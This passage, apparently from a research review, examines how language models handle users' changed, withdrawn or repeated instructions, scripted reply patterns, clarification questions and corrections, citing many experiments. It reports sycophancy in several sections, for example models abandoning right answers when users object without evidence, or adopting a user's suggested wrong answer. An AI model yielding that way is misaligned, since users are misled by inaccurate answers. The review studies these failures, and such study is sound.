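| School mathematics | 99.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 80.5 |
| Database queries | 80.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
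| Research by searching documents | 65.0 | 46.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Software repairs | 86.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |

Plain corrections did little harm, which fits the small difference between Neutral and Revised in Intent-Eval. Switching was harder in mathematics and database queries. One user who has been asking for a list of bank customers says, "instead of listing them, I want the count." The model has to return a count instead of a list but keep the conditions that the customers are women, were born before 1950 and live in the district of Sokolov.

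On the 50 software tasks, GPT 5.5's fall from 86% to 80% is a difference of three tasks, and its rise from 86% to 90% with revisions alone is a difference of two. GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 scored 56% to 84% on software with single messages, but all scored zero with six changes. These zeros are almost no evidence about understanding, because agents such as GPT 5.1 used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly by searching through files. Tack and colleagues found that fewer than 4% of calls ran or edited any code. When they gave DeepSeek V3.2, which tended to hit the limit, 200 calls per turn, it scored 76% both with and without the changes.

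A model may fail after a switch because it has lost track of what the user wants, or because it cannot carry out a request it has tracked correctly. To distinguish these causes, Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 after each turn of the mathematics conversations to state what the user currently wanted. Another model judged 96% of these statements correct in conversations with two revisions, but 82% in those with two switches. GPT 5.1's final answers showed a similar drop, from 96.5% to 87.0%. Most of its failures after a switch therefore seem to come from losing track of what the user wants.

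Models can also have difficulty acting on the right requirements. In the database conversations, repeating the user's current goal and conditions in every message raised GPT 5.5's score after switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with a single message. The old requests apparently interfered slightly even when the model had a correct list of requirements.

### The same request by different routes

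If a model works from a record of the instructions in effect, it should not matter how the user arrived at them. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five changes to real software projects. In one, a program must report an error if a required password or key is missing, but may carry on if an optional one is missing. The rules were stated directly, stated twice, split into two parts, given as a replacement for an older rule, or given together with a temporary rule that the user then cancelled. Agents saw all the messages before writing any code.

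Agents succeeded in 78.8% of cases with the direct version and an average of 78.7% with the other four. The average success rate was no lower when the user replaced an old rule (81.1%) or cancelled a temporary one (80.3%). However, in 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one of the other four. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents are sensitive to how a request reaches its final form.

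That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Repetition alone turned 19 of the 100 successes into failures, more than replacement (8) or cancellation (13), so the problem is not specific to changes of mind. The wording may not be the cause at all, because an agent that failed at random one time in ten would fail at least one of four further attempts about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). The experiment does not compare the 35 failures with what happens when agents receive the direct version five separate times. The averages are better evidence and suggest that agents can usually disregard a withdrawn rule when they have the whole history before they begin.

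*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models keep following a user's rule over a long conversation. Simulated users ask 50 questions about everyday matters and require every answer to follow a rule taken from real conversations, such as using no pronouns. When the rule stayed the same, average accuracy over 11 models fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. When the user replaced the rule every five or ten turns, accuracy returned to its original level after each change, then often fell faster than before.

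The jumps show that an old rule does not stop a model from adopting its replacement. The declines are harder to explain if the model keeps a stable record of what the user wants, since the user wants the rule just as much nine turns later. They suggest that an instruction has more influence when it is recent. But people also forget instructions over 50 questions, and Canaverde and colleagues did not test people or check whether replies still followed the old rule in addition to the new one.

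### Interrupting a model at work

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents with changes to the request about 60% of the way through tasks on websites, including an online shop and a map. After a correction, Claude Opus 4.5 completed more than half of the tasks within about 15 further actions. Agents that never received the correction almost never reached the corrected goal, so Claude's success must have come from using it. Tests in which the user withdrew a requirement were less informative, because agents often reached the right result without being told about the withdrawal.

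Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, inserted corrections into the middle of a model's written reasoning. In one programming problem, a jury gives each band a score from 0 to *y*, and the correction changes the lowest score to 1. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when corrections came late. Wu and colleagues attribute about 80% of the errors after corrections to what they call self-doubt, in which the model acknowledged the correction, compared it with the original problem, and expressed doubt that the correction was right.

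This misunderstanding is odd because the model understands the correction but doubts that it came from the user. The doubt is partly reasonable, since the correction appears within the model's own reasoning and the original problem still contradicts it. Instructions at the start had warned the models that the user might send updates, but they still had to decide whether this was one. When the researchers added a sentence, in the model's voice, confirming that the update came from the user, the loss disappeared on the easier mathematics problems. It shrank but remained on competition mathematics and programming, where the model had more work to redo. All the models in the main experiment were fairly small open ones, because the companies behind most commercial models don't let outsiders edit the models' reasoning.

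### Whether a change reaches what depends on it

Replacing 4 bags with 2 is only useful if the model also updates the total. Intent-Eval tests this only to a limited extent, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose changes that affect a single requirement. In the command tasks, where the user changes one value in a function call, the eight models did about equally well in Neutral and Revised. In mathematics, where a new number alters the rest of the calculation, they did 4.7 points worse in Revised.

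Models may therefore find it harder to redo a calculation than to swap a value, but one of the printed errors occurred simply because the model never swapped the value. Greta receives $2,400, puts half into retirement and spends 20% on a car payment. The user proposes 21% for the car and accepts the change. Claude Sonnet 5 still calculated with 20% and reported that Greta had $720 left, when the answer was $696.

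Models can often identify what a change affects when asked directly. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) describes a method that has a model identify which requirements of an engineering project are affected by a change to another requirement. On a new industrial dataset, the method found 85.7% of the affected requirements while selecting only 3.0% of the full list for an engineer to inspect. Adding background knowledge about the field raised the share of affected requirements found to 95.8%.

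Agents can make mistakes when carrying out a revision. In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026), agents maintain projects whose files depend on one another. One attempted repair reduced failed local checks from three to two but raised incorrect items from four to six, because the agent had made the packaging match a product that was itself wrong. This is a single example, but it shows that an agent can make two parts of a project agree while leaving the original error in place.

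In other cases, the user doesn't mention what a change affects. *STALE* (2026) calls these propagated conflicts. In its example, a user who is used to life in Portland later mentions that the dry heat drove a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. The user has presumably moved somewhere much hotter, so any earlier assumptions about the climate or local shops need to change too. The grandmother's diet is a similar case.

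The opposite mistake is to change too much. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) finds that models tend to change an answer when someone withdraws a piece of support for it, even if the answer is still justified. Such a model might drop the roast chicken when the user withdraws only one of several reasons for choosing it. A fair test therefore has to check which dishes the model keeps as well as which it removes.

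These findings suggest that models can often identify what a change affects but do not reliably use that information when revising. A model might correctly list every salty dish when asked and still leave the stir-fry in the new menu. However, the evidence comes from different models and tasks, and none of these studies compares the two abilities in the same conversation.

### Training models to follow what is in effect

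Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the confusion with a method similar to the one in *Found in Conversation*, in which a model learns to answer at the end of a conversation as it would if it had received the whole task in one message. Unlike that method, theirs makes this message depend on the user's decision, so it mentions 4 bags if the user rejected the change and 2 if the user accepted it.

Across four fairly small models, the average score rose from 40.31% to 51.12%. The improvement was largest where the user changed nothing.

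| Condition | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.10% | 59.42% |
| Neutral | 42.71% | 55.55% |
| Revised | 40.96% | 50.93% |
| Retained | 31.46% | 38.57% |

After training, the difference between Neutral and Retained, the best measure of the harm from a rejected suggestion, grew from 11.3 to 17.0 points. On mathematics, Qwen3-8B's score in Retained fell from 37.86% to 23.30%. The training made the models better at finishing a task over several turns, but not at disregarding a rejected suggestion. On commands, Gemma 4's score in Original rose from 40.38% to 82.69%, though some of the gain on commands may come from learning to put every call in the final reply.

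In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) found one reason why such training may fall short. Their simulated users add, change and withdraw rules about format, such as writing in capitals or ending with a certain phrase. Llama 3.1 8B initially obeyed 11.0% of the withdrawn rules. Varshney and Yadav then trained it to list the current and withdrawn rules before each reply. The list was exactly right in 92% of turns, but the model obeyed 25.8% of the withdrawn rules. It had become more likely to follow rules in general, including those that no longer applied.

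Even a correct list of rules can make things worse if it includes the withdrawn ones. When Varshney and Yadav gave the untrained model a correct list with the withdrawn rules under the heading "do not follow", it obeyed 33.3% of them. With a list of only the current rules, it obeyed 8.4% of the withdrawn rules. This is what one would expect if mentioning a rule makes the model more likely to act on it, regardless of the surrounding words. It also means that a model's correct statement of what the user wants is weak evidence that its reply depends on that statement.

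Training on pairs of replies did help. In each pair, the worse reply followed a withdrawn rule and the better one followed only the current rules. This training reduced the share of withdrawn rules that the model followed to 4.2%, while its lists stayed about as accurate. In conversations that included unfamiliar kinds of rule, the share was 9.4%, compared with 13.0% without this training. Varshney and Yadav saw a similar improvement in Qwen2.5-7B, but they did not test larger models or rules about content. The training also lowered Llama's score on a standard test of following instructions in single messages by 6.5 points.

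## Experiments that set an instruction against a pattern

A model's context includes its own earlier replies, and a run of similar replies forms a pattern that the model could continue. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) sets such a pattern against an instruction. The user asks for one thing and never takes it back, but in every scripted reply the assistant does something else. The model then answers one more question without a script.

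### "USA" against "EU"

In the simplest version, the user tells the model to answer every question in the conversation with "USA". The user then asks who wrote *Anna Karenina*, what the chemical symbol for oxygen is, and what the capital of Ireland is, and each time the scripted reply is "EU". Nothing in the context shows that the model didn't write these replies itself. After 1 to 50 of them, the user asks another question, such as the atomic number of carbon, and the model replies freely. "USA" counts as following the instruction and "EU" as following the pattern. Neither answer has anything to do with carbon, so the model's knowledge of chemistry makes no difference.

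Camassa and Shiller tested 13 models on conversations with 12 different numbers of scripted replies, using 35 sets of questions for each number. Five of the instructions were to give a fixed reply like "USA". Another eight were to do a task, such as translating each question into Russian when the scripted replies translate it into French, or writing code in JavaScript when they use Python. The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over the conversation lengths.

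| Model | Fixed replies | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Hermes-4 70B, without reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Mean of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

With fixed replies, four models, including GPT-5.2, scored 50% or below after just one reply, while Llama 3.3 still scored 95% after 50 replies. Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation for Llama's result. General ability does not explain it, since scores with fixed replies did not correlate significantly with either of two standard benchmarks.

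Post-training affects how often a model follows instructions. A version of Olmo post-trained only to imitate example replies followed the task instructions 4% of the time, and further training on preferences between replies raised this to 22%.

### Instructions the model would rather not follow

In two pairs of conditions, Camassa and Shiller swapped the instruction and the pattern. In the first pair, models followed the instruction 33% of the time when the user asked for "The earth is round" and the script supplied "The earth is flat", and 23% of the time when the sentences were swapped. In the second pair, they followed it 32% of the time when the user asked for "I love being helpful" and the script supplied "I hate being helpful", and 18% of the time when these were swapped.

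Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for about half of the average difference. It followed 87% of instructions that agreed with known facts or its trained values and 6% of those that disagreed, a gap of 81 points. The user's request is equally clear in both cases, so a model guided only by the request would treat them alike, as would a model that only copied its previous replies. Opus's replies evidently also depend on what it would tend to say without the instruction.

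The gap is hard to interpret beyond that, because swapping the sentences changes two things at once. When the user asks for "The earth is flat", the instruction goes against what Opus learned in training, and the scripted replies agree with that training. The result may even make some sense, since a user who asks for a flat earth, gets a round one and carries on may have been joking. The gap also depends on the format. When models had to express a liking or dislike of being helpful in full answers, Opus's gap shrank to 1 point, while Kimi K2 followed the instruction to express dislike 51 points more often than the instruction to express liking.

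### Reasoning and self-prediction

Models did much better when they could reason in writing before answering. With fixed replies, GPT-5.2 rose from 17% to 64% and Hermes-4 from 2% to 68%. On tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% and Hermes-4 from 4% to 60%.

The 17% for GPT-5.2 conflicts with the 10% in the table above. Camassa and Shiller report both figures for the same model and kind of instruction without explaining the difference. The two sets of results also differ on whether the model first fell to 50% after one scripted reply or two, so rounding cannot be the cause. The results probably come from different runs or different selections of trials. With either figure, reasoning added about 50 points.

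Camassa and Shiller quote three pieces of reasoning from Hermes-4 that ended in failure. After 43 French translations, the model wrote that the user "might have intended French, and the initial instruction was a mistake". When the user had asked for "I hate being helpful", it concluded that the assistant must be programmed to avoid negative statements. In the third, it identified the "EU" replies as wrong and wrote that it would answer "USA" from then on, but it still answered "EU".

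Only the first of these treats the pattern as evidence of what the user wants. The third resembles Varshney and Yadav's finding that a model can list the current rules correctly and still obey a withdrawn one. However, three chosen examples cannot show how common each kind of failure is.

The models' predictions of their own behaviour were not much use either. In a separate test with fixed replies, the user asked the model, just before the last question, whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time, but always predicting the pattern would have been right 73.2% of the time, because the models followed the instruction in only 26.8% of these trials. Llama 3.3 predicted in 13.8% of trials that it would follow the instruction, but it did so in 93.1%. Asking for a prediction also changed how some models behaved. The rate of following the instruction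 rose from 10% to 33% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 41% to 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Varied replies

Most models resisted the pattern better on tasks than with fixed replies. Unlike fixed replies, tasks require the model to deal with what the question says, and the replies vary from turn to turn. To test these two differences separately, Camassa and Shiller gave three models two further kinds of instruction. One required attention to the question but allowed only a one-word reply. The other asked for one to three sentences on a set topic, whatever the question was.

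| Instruction | Scripted replies | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed reply | Another fixed reply | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question as "science" or "humanities" | "economics" | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Write about geography | Facts about animals | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Write about an animal | Facts about geography | 40% | 94% | 73% |

Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied output helps models keep following the instruction and that engaging with the question does not. The results for Gemma and GPT-5.2 fit this conclusion, but Llama did much worse with varied output. Camassa and Shiller describe Llama as near its ceiling in all these conditions, which is hard to reconcile with its 51% result. Both Llama models also did worse on tasks than with fixed replies in the main experiment, while the other 11 models did better.

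The varied replies were also longer. A few extra words alone do not seem to help, since models did badly with whole sentences about the shape of the earth. But Camassa and Shiller did not test a long paragraph repeated word for word.

### Copying as a mechanism

Camassa and Shiller suggest that fixed replies are so hard to resist because of induction heads. These are attention heads, the units that perform attention within a layer, that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more probable. In an example from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a model that has processed "The cat sat on the mat" and reaches "The cat" again is more likely to continue with "sat on the mat".

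In the "USA" conversation, "EU" has always come straight after the marker that opens the assistant's reply. When the marker appears again, an induction head would favour "EU". It would do the same if the reply were a nonsense word, and it needs no information about what the user wants, so this is plain pattern completion. When every reply is different, the induction head has no single continuation to copy.

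Camassa and Shiller did not look inside the models, so this remains a hypothesis. They also cite Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, for the idea that induction heads can drown out other heads. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) credits that idea to different researchers, and Yin and Steinhardt's main result points to a different kind of head. They switched off different heads in 12 models and measured how well each model could still pick up a task from ten examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, losing induction heads did about as little harm as losing random ones, provided that function-vector heads, which encode the task the examples have in common, stayed on.

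Camassa and Shiller associate function vectors with resistance to the pattern. But function-vector heads could also encode a task from examples like the 43 French translations, and that task would be translating into French. These heads might therefore strengthen the pattern as easily as the instruction.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head, which copies the meanings of whole words rather than the exact text and helps with translation.

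A model can also copy and infer at once. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sequences of words produced by wandering around a hidden ring or grid. The model could predict the next word by copying earlier steps or by working out the shape. They found signs of both, and when they altered the internal activity that distinguished ring from grid, the predictions shifted accordingly. Evidence of copying in the "EU" replies would therefore not show that the model was only copying.

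### When the user does not complain

Following the pattern could also be a reasonable interpretation of what the user wants. In the longest conversations, the user has received "EU" 50 times and asked the next question each time. Clark and Lewis both hold that moving on without objecting can count as acceptance. A human assistant who had answered 43 questions in French without complaint might well decide that French was fine.

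How quickly should silence change a reader's mind? Suppose the model starts out 99% sure that the user wants "USA". Suppose also that a user who wants it would let a wrong reply pass half of the time, while a user who no longer cares would always let it pass. After *N* unchallenged replies, the odds that the user still wants "USA" are

99 × 0.5ᴺ to 1.

The odds are about 50 to 1 after one reply and fall below 1 to 1 after seven. With these invented numbers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched at about the right time, since it first fell to 50% after eight scripted replies. The models that switched after one reply did so far too early. Silence is even weaker evidence if a user who overlooks one wrong reply tends to overlook them all.

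Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that a similar formula describes a real model well. They gave Llama 3.1 8B scripted answers in the character of, for example, someone who believes that life has no meaning, and measured how likely the model was to continue in character. They model this as a belief about whether the character *c* or its opposite *c′* is speaking, given the context *x*:

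log [*P*(*c* | *x*) / *P*(*c′* | *x*)] = log [*P*(*c*) / *P*(*c′*)] + log [*P*(*x* | *c*) / *P*(*x* | *c′*)].

The first term on the right is the model's initial leaning, and the second is the evidence from the scripted answers. Behaviour changes slowly at first, then suddenly as the evidence outweighs the leaning. Across five characters, the formula's predictions on held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

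But this belief is about who is speaking, not what the user wants. A model could infer that it is playing an assistant who says "EU" without inferring anything about whether the user is satisfied.

The follow-up experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that models read silence as consent. Silence after fifty unwanted facts about geography is just as good evidence of a tolerant user as silence after fifty replies of "EU", yet GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 94% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. The gains from reasoning are also evidence against the idea, because if the models had been drawing a sensible conclusion from the user's silence, more reasoning should not have led them to follow the instruction again so often.

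Models also imitate their earlier replies when nothing suggests that anyone approved of them. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had written their own earlier replies and received a response from their environment after each move, such as hitting the same obstacle again in a maze. As the history grew, the models paid more attention to their previous replies, especially to words in the same position as the one they were writing. Qwen3-8B scored 39% in a maze with its full history and 83% when software regularly deleted most of it, though deleting the history also shortens the context, which may help for other reasons.

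Telling the model that its earlier replies were scripted is a direct test of the argument about silence. Scripted replies carry no information about the user's wishes, so a model that had been treating them as evidence should go back to "USA" almost every time. Camassa and Shiller tried this with six models. The user told the model in advance that its replies would be fixed as "EU" for a while, and that it should take care to answer "USA" once this stopped.

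| Model | Without the explanation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 14% | 54% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% |

Five models improved, but only GPT-5.2 came close to following the instruction every time. It scored 73% without the explanation, so far above its score in the main experiment that this test probably used the version that reasons. For the other four, misplaced trust in the user's silence can explain at most part of the failure.

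Even the improvements are ambiguous, because the explanation also repeats the instruction. There was no control message of similar length that repeated the instruction without mentioning a script. If such a message helped just as much, that would mean the models were responding to the reminder rather than to the reason for ignoring the earlier replies.

Noise cannot explain Llama's drop, though Camassa and Shiller attribute it to noise because they ran only 15 trials for each conversation length. If Llama's true success rate were 95%, the chance of eight or fewer successes in 15 trials would be less than 1 in 100,000, and the 52% is an average over several lengths, so it comes from more than 15 trials. Llama may have taken the explanation as a request to keep saying "EU".

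### Habits in people

People also follow habits against instructions they understand perfectly well. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, had 28 people practise for six days, over 1,440 trials, whether to phone or cycle to each of four coloured buildings. The researchers then told them that the right response had changed for two of the buildings, and checked that they had learned the new ones. With less than half a second to respond, people were right 64% of the time for the changed buildings and 89% for the others. With more than 1.1 seconds, they gave the old response about 28 percentage points less often. (Extra time gave no such clear benefit in a second experiment, where people had to stop responding to some buildings altogether.)

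Slips can happen without time pressure too. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* (Roca, García and colleagues, 2018) describes a healthy 70-year-old lawyer who spent a minute listing words that begin with "p" and then had to list animals. She named several without trouble, came to one that began with "p", and went back to listing "p" words that were not animals. The paper also cites experiments in which people ignored a rule they could state correctly before and after the task, much as Hermes-4 resolved to say "USA" and said "EU".

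So a model that follows a pattern instead of an instruction may still have understood the instruction. Written reasoning seems to give models some of the benefit that extra time gives people. The comparison is limited, though, because Rafei and colleagues needed days of practice and a deadline of a fraction of a second to make people slip, whereas some models followed the pattern after one reply that they had not even written. People's tendency to match the other speaker's style in ordinary dialogue would not explain the models' slips either, since the user in these conversations never says "EU".

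Camassa and Shiller did not test people on their conversations. A person who took over after 50 replies of "EU" might well ask whether the user still wanted "USA". A model that asked that would have received no credit, because the scoring for fixed replies accepted only the exact words.

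## Conversation logs and scripted dialogues on clarification and correction

People can ask when they are unsure what someone wants, and correct a listener who has misunderstood them. In the dinner conversation, the model might ask whether the grandmother eats alone, and the user might point out that the new menu still contains ham. According to Clark, people establish common ground through exchanges like these. Researchers can count these exchanges in records of real conversations, or script one side of a conversation and see how the other responds.

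### Who asks the questions

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) counted such exchanges in three collections of English conversations. WildChat and Bing Chat contain people's conversations with chatbots that ran on OpenAI models. MultiWOZ contains conversations between two people, one of whom plays the assistant.

GPT-4o-mini labelled every message. A clarification settles what somebody meant, such as "Do you mean dinners for one?" A follow-up builds on something already understood and asks for more, such as "Does she like fish?" An overresponse gives more than the other person reasonably asked for. To check the labels, three of the researchers labelled 108 messages. They disagreed at first, mostly over whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. After a discussion and a second round, they reached a kappa of 0.71, on a scale where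 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini's F1 score, which is 1 when a labeller misses no labels and adds no wrong ones, averaged 0.75. It was 0.67 for clarifications, of which the sample contained only seven.

| | Chatbot logs | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|
| User turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User follow-ups for each assistant follow-up | 15.6 | 1.7 |
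| Assistant turns that give more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that models were three times less likely than humans to clarify, but the humans in that comparison are the chatbots' users, who have different things to ask about than an assistant does. In MultiWOZ, people who played the assistant clarified in 2% of their turns, as often as the chatbots did. The chatbots' low rate therefore doesn't show that they lack a habit human assistants have. This comparison is rough, because the tasks differ between the collections and MultiWOZ contributed only 490 dialogues with about one assistant message each, so 2% is around ten messages.

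The human assistants did stand out for asking far more follow-up questions and rarely saying more than they needed to. A long reply can partly replace a question. Instead of asking how many people will eat, a chatbot can price the menu for one and for two. A person would need several minutes to type that, while a chatbot needs a few seconds, so a chatbot may ask less even when it has detected that information is missing.

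The chatbots' users corrected the assistant or reworded a request in about 23% of their turns, compared with 7% in MultiWOZ. In WildChat, the chance of such a message rose from 12% to 30% when the previous message was also one. This does not show that one misunderstanding causes the next, because some requests are harder than others.

Shaikh and colleagues also built a test from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat, using a model that predicts from the first message alone how the user will continue. Seven chat models asked a suitable question in only 2.2% of the cases that supposedly called for one, and asked no question in 96% of the cases that did not. One message that supposedly called for a question was "What causes tailbone pain?", but many people who typed that would prefer a list of causes.

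The WildChat conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and most of them ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied newer models in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*. They took 250 complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant and wrote two vaguer versions of each. One of the original requests asks for a summary of an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. The first vaguer version drops the word "summarize" but keeps the details. The second is just "Help me work on this article".

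With the vaguest requests, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%. When the requests kept their details, GPT-5.4 asked only 1.6% of the time, but it may have been right not to ask more often. A request for five bullet points on the economic implications of an article is almost certainly a request for a summary, whereas "Help me work on this article" doesn't indicate what the user wants. Zhang and colleagues did not test how often people would ask, but a human assistant would very likely ask more than one time in ten when a request is that vague.

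### Repair

People fix problems in conversation in fairly regular ways, which the sociologists Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks described in 1977 as repair. A repair has a trouble source that caused the problem, an initiation that signals it, and a completion that solves it. The person who initiates a repair may also complete it or leave that to the other person, and people generally prefer speakers to fix their own words. If the model asks "Low-salt, or no salt at all?", it initiates a repair that the user completes. If the user reads the new menu and asks "Are you sure about the soup?", the model has to complete the repair.

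Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested five models on 2,511 school mathematics problems that have an answer and 2,600 that do not. In one of the unsolvable problems, Faye lays out 16 rows with –6 crayons in each, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that she had –96 crayons. A model that initiates repair should respond that such a problem makes no sense or lacks a number. The models solved 85% to 98% of the solvable problems but responded properly to only 18% to 45% of the unsolvable ones.

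The user then replied in one of three ways:

1. "Are you sure?"
2. "Are you sure that" the model's answer "is correct?"
3. "Shouldn't it be 36?"

None of the solvable problems had 36 as the right answer. The table shows the results on those problems as a range over the three replies.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
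| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | up to 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |

GPT-4o kept over 70% of its wrong answers on both solvable and unsolvable problems, so the fact that it also kept its right answers is weak evidence that it had checked them. The DeepSeek model corrected most of its wrong answers but also abandoned a large share of its right ones. Because 95% of its first answers were right, it lost more than ten right answers for each one it gained when asked "Are you sure?" (The paper elsewhere gives its overall accuracy after the follow-ups as 37%, which is too low to fit these figures but is also a drop.) On the unsolvable problems, its readiness to change answers raised its accuracy from 18% to 54%.

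Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to do best, since it kept its right answers and corrected some wrong ones. But when the user suggested 36 for an unsolvable problem, Claude had no worked-out answer of its own to keep, and it gave the user's answer 1,127 times.

### Reasons and pressure

Firm and pliable models can both handle corrections badly, because a model should change its answer when given a reason but not when merely pressured. This is Grice's distinction between a reason and a cause, applied to corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures responses to pressure and to reasons separately. The first rate, which should be low, is the share of right answers that a model abandons when the user disagrees without offering evidence. The second, which should be high, is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when it receives a relevant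 note, such as a sentence from an encyclopedia naming Max Bruch as the composer of a violin concerto.

Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones, while Qwen3-8B abandoned 17.1% and corrected 53.7%. Training Llama to resist pressure often made it less responsive to evidence. On one set of claims to verify, the training lowered the rate at which Llama abandoned right answers by 33 percentage points, but it also lowered the rate of justified corrections by about 50 points.

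These rates do not quite settle whether a model can tell good suggestions from bad, because pressure and evidence were tested on different questions. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tests a model on the same mathematics problem with a valid hint and with a wrong one. With four ordinary prompting methods, GPT-5.1 accepted every valid hint and followed about 8% to 11% of the wrong ones. So on problems it can check, at least one recent model mostly responds to the merits of what the user says.

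"Are you sure?" gives no argument, but it is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, since users probably ask it more often when something looks wrong. It therefore makes sense for a model to check its answer and change it only if it finds a mistake. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, looked for this behavior in arithmetic problems where a model must track two counters through many rounds. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection so they could subtract the answer changes that would have happened anyway.

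Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies when the user didn't object and in 70% to 91% after most kinds of polite objection. Between 85% and 94% of those replies ended with the right answer, and the model gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Measuring only how often a model changes its answer would miss these differences.

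In a further test, Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a full derivation with one faulty round and presented it as the model's own earlier reply. Under two kinds of objection, the model corrected the faulty derivation 57% and 38% of the time, but abandoned a sound one only 6% and 4% of the time. This is close to the pattern we should expect from a model that yields to reasons. The result does not rule out a learned habit of recalculating after an objection, but recalculating is an appropriate response, and the habit alone would not enable the model to distinguish sound derivations from faulty ones.

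Whether a model rechecks its answer when challenged depends on how much room it has to reply and whether there is something to calculate. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the length allowed for a model's reply determines whether it responds to an objection by correcting itself or giving in. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), when users challenge short factual answers without giving a reason, models abandon right answers and don't fix wrong ones. A model can redo a sum, but if it has named the wrong composer for a concerto, thinking again may only produce another name.

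Repeating the challenge makes matters worse. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, sent fairly small, older models the same challenge nine times in a row. Suppose each challenge turns a right answer wrong with probability *p* and a wrong answer right with probability *q*. After many challenges, the accuracy settles at

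*q* / (*p* + *q*),

whatever it was at the start. For Gemini 1.5 Flash and "Are you sure?", this predicts a fall from 41.4% to 25.8% on multiple-choice mathematics problems. When the user only repeated the question, accuracy hardly moved, so the challenge did the damage. On a very hard exam, where GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10%, accuracy rose by about two points instead. He and colleagues suspect that the model was switching at random, which helps someone who starts with mostly wrong answers. A user who keeps asking has given no new reason, and these models behaved as if each repetition were one.

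Researchers usually call this kind of yielding sycophancy and explain it as an attempt to please the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) doubt that this is the main explanation. They attributed the same suggestions, half of them correct, either to the user or to a source such as a textbook or an expert.

| Model | Follows the user | Follows the reliable source |
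|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |

Opus 5 resists users well, but it resists good sources too, which makes its resistance much less impressive. The models also yielded about as often when they were told that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer, so a calculated attempt to please is unlikely. Approval could still play a part, because a habit that a model acquired by pleasing raters could persist when there is nobody to please.

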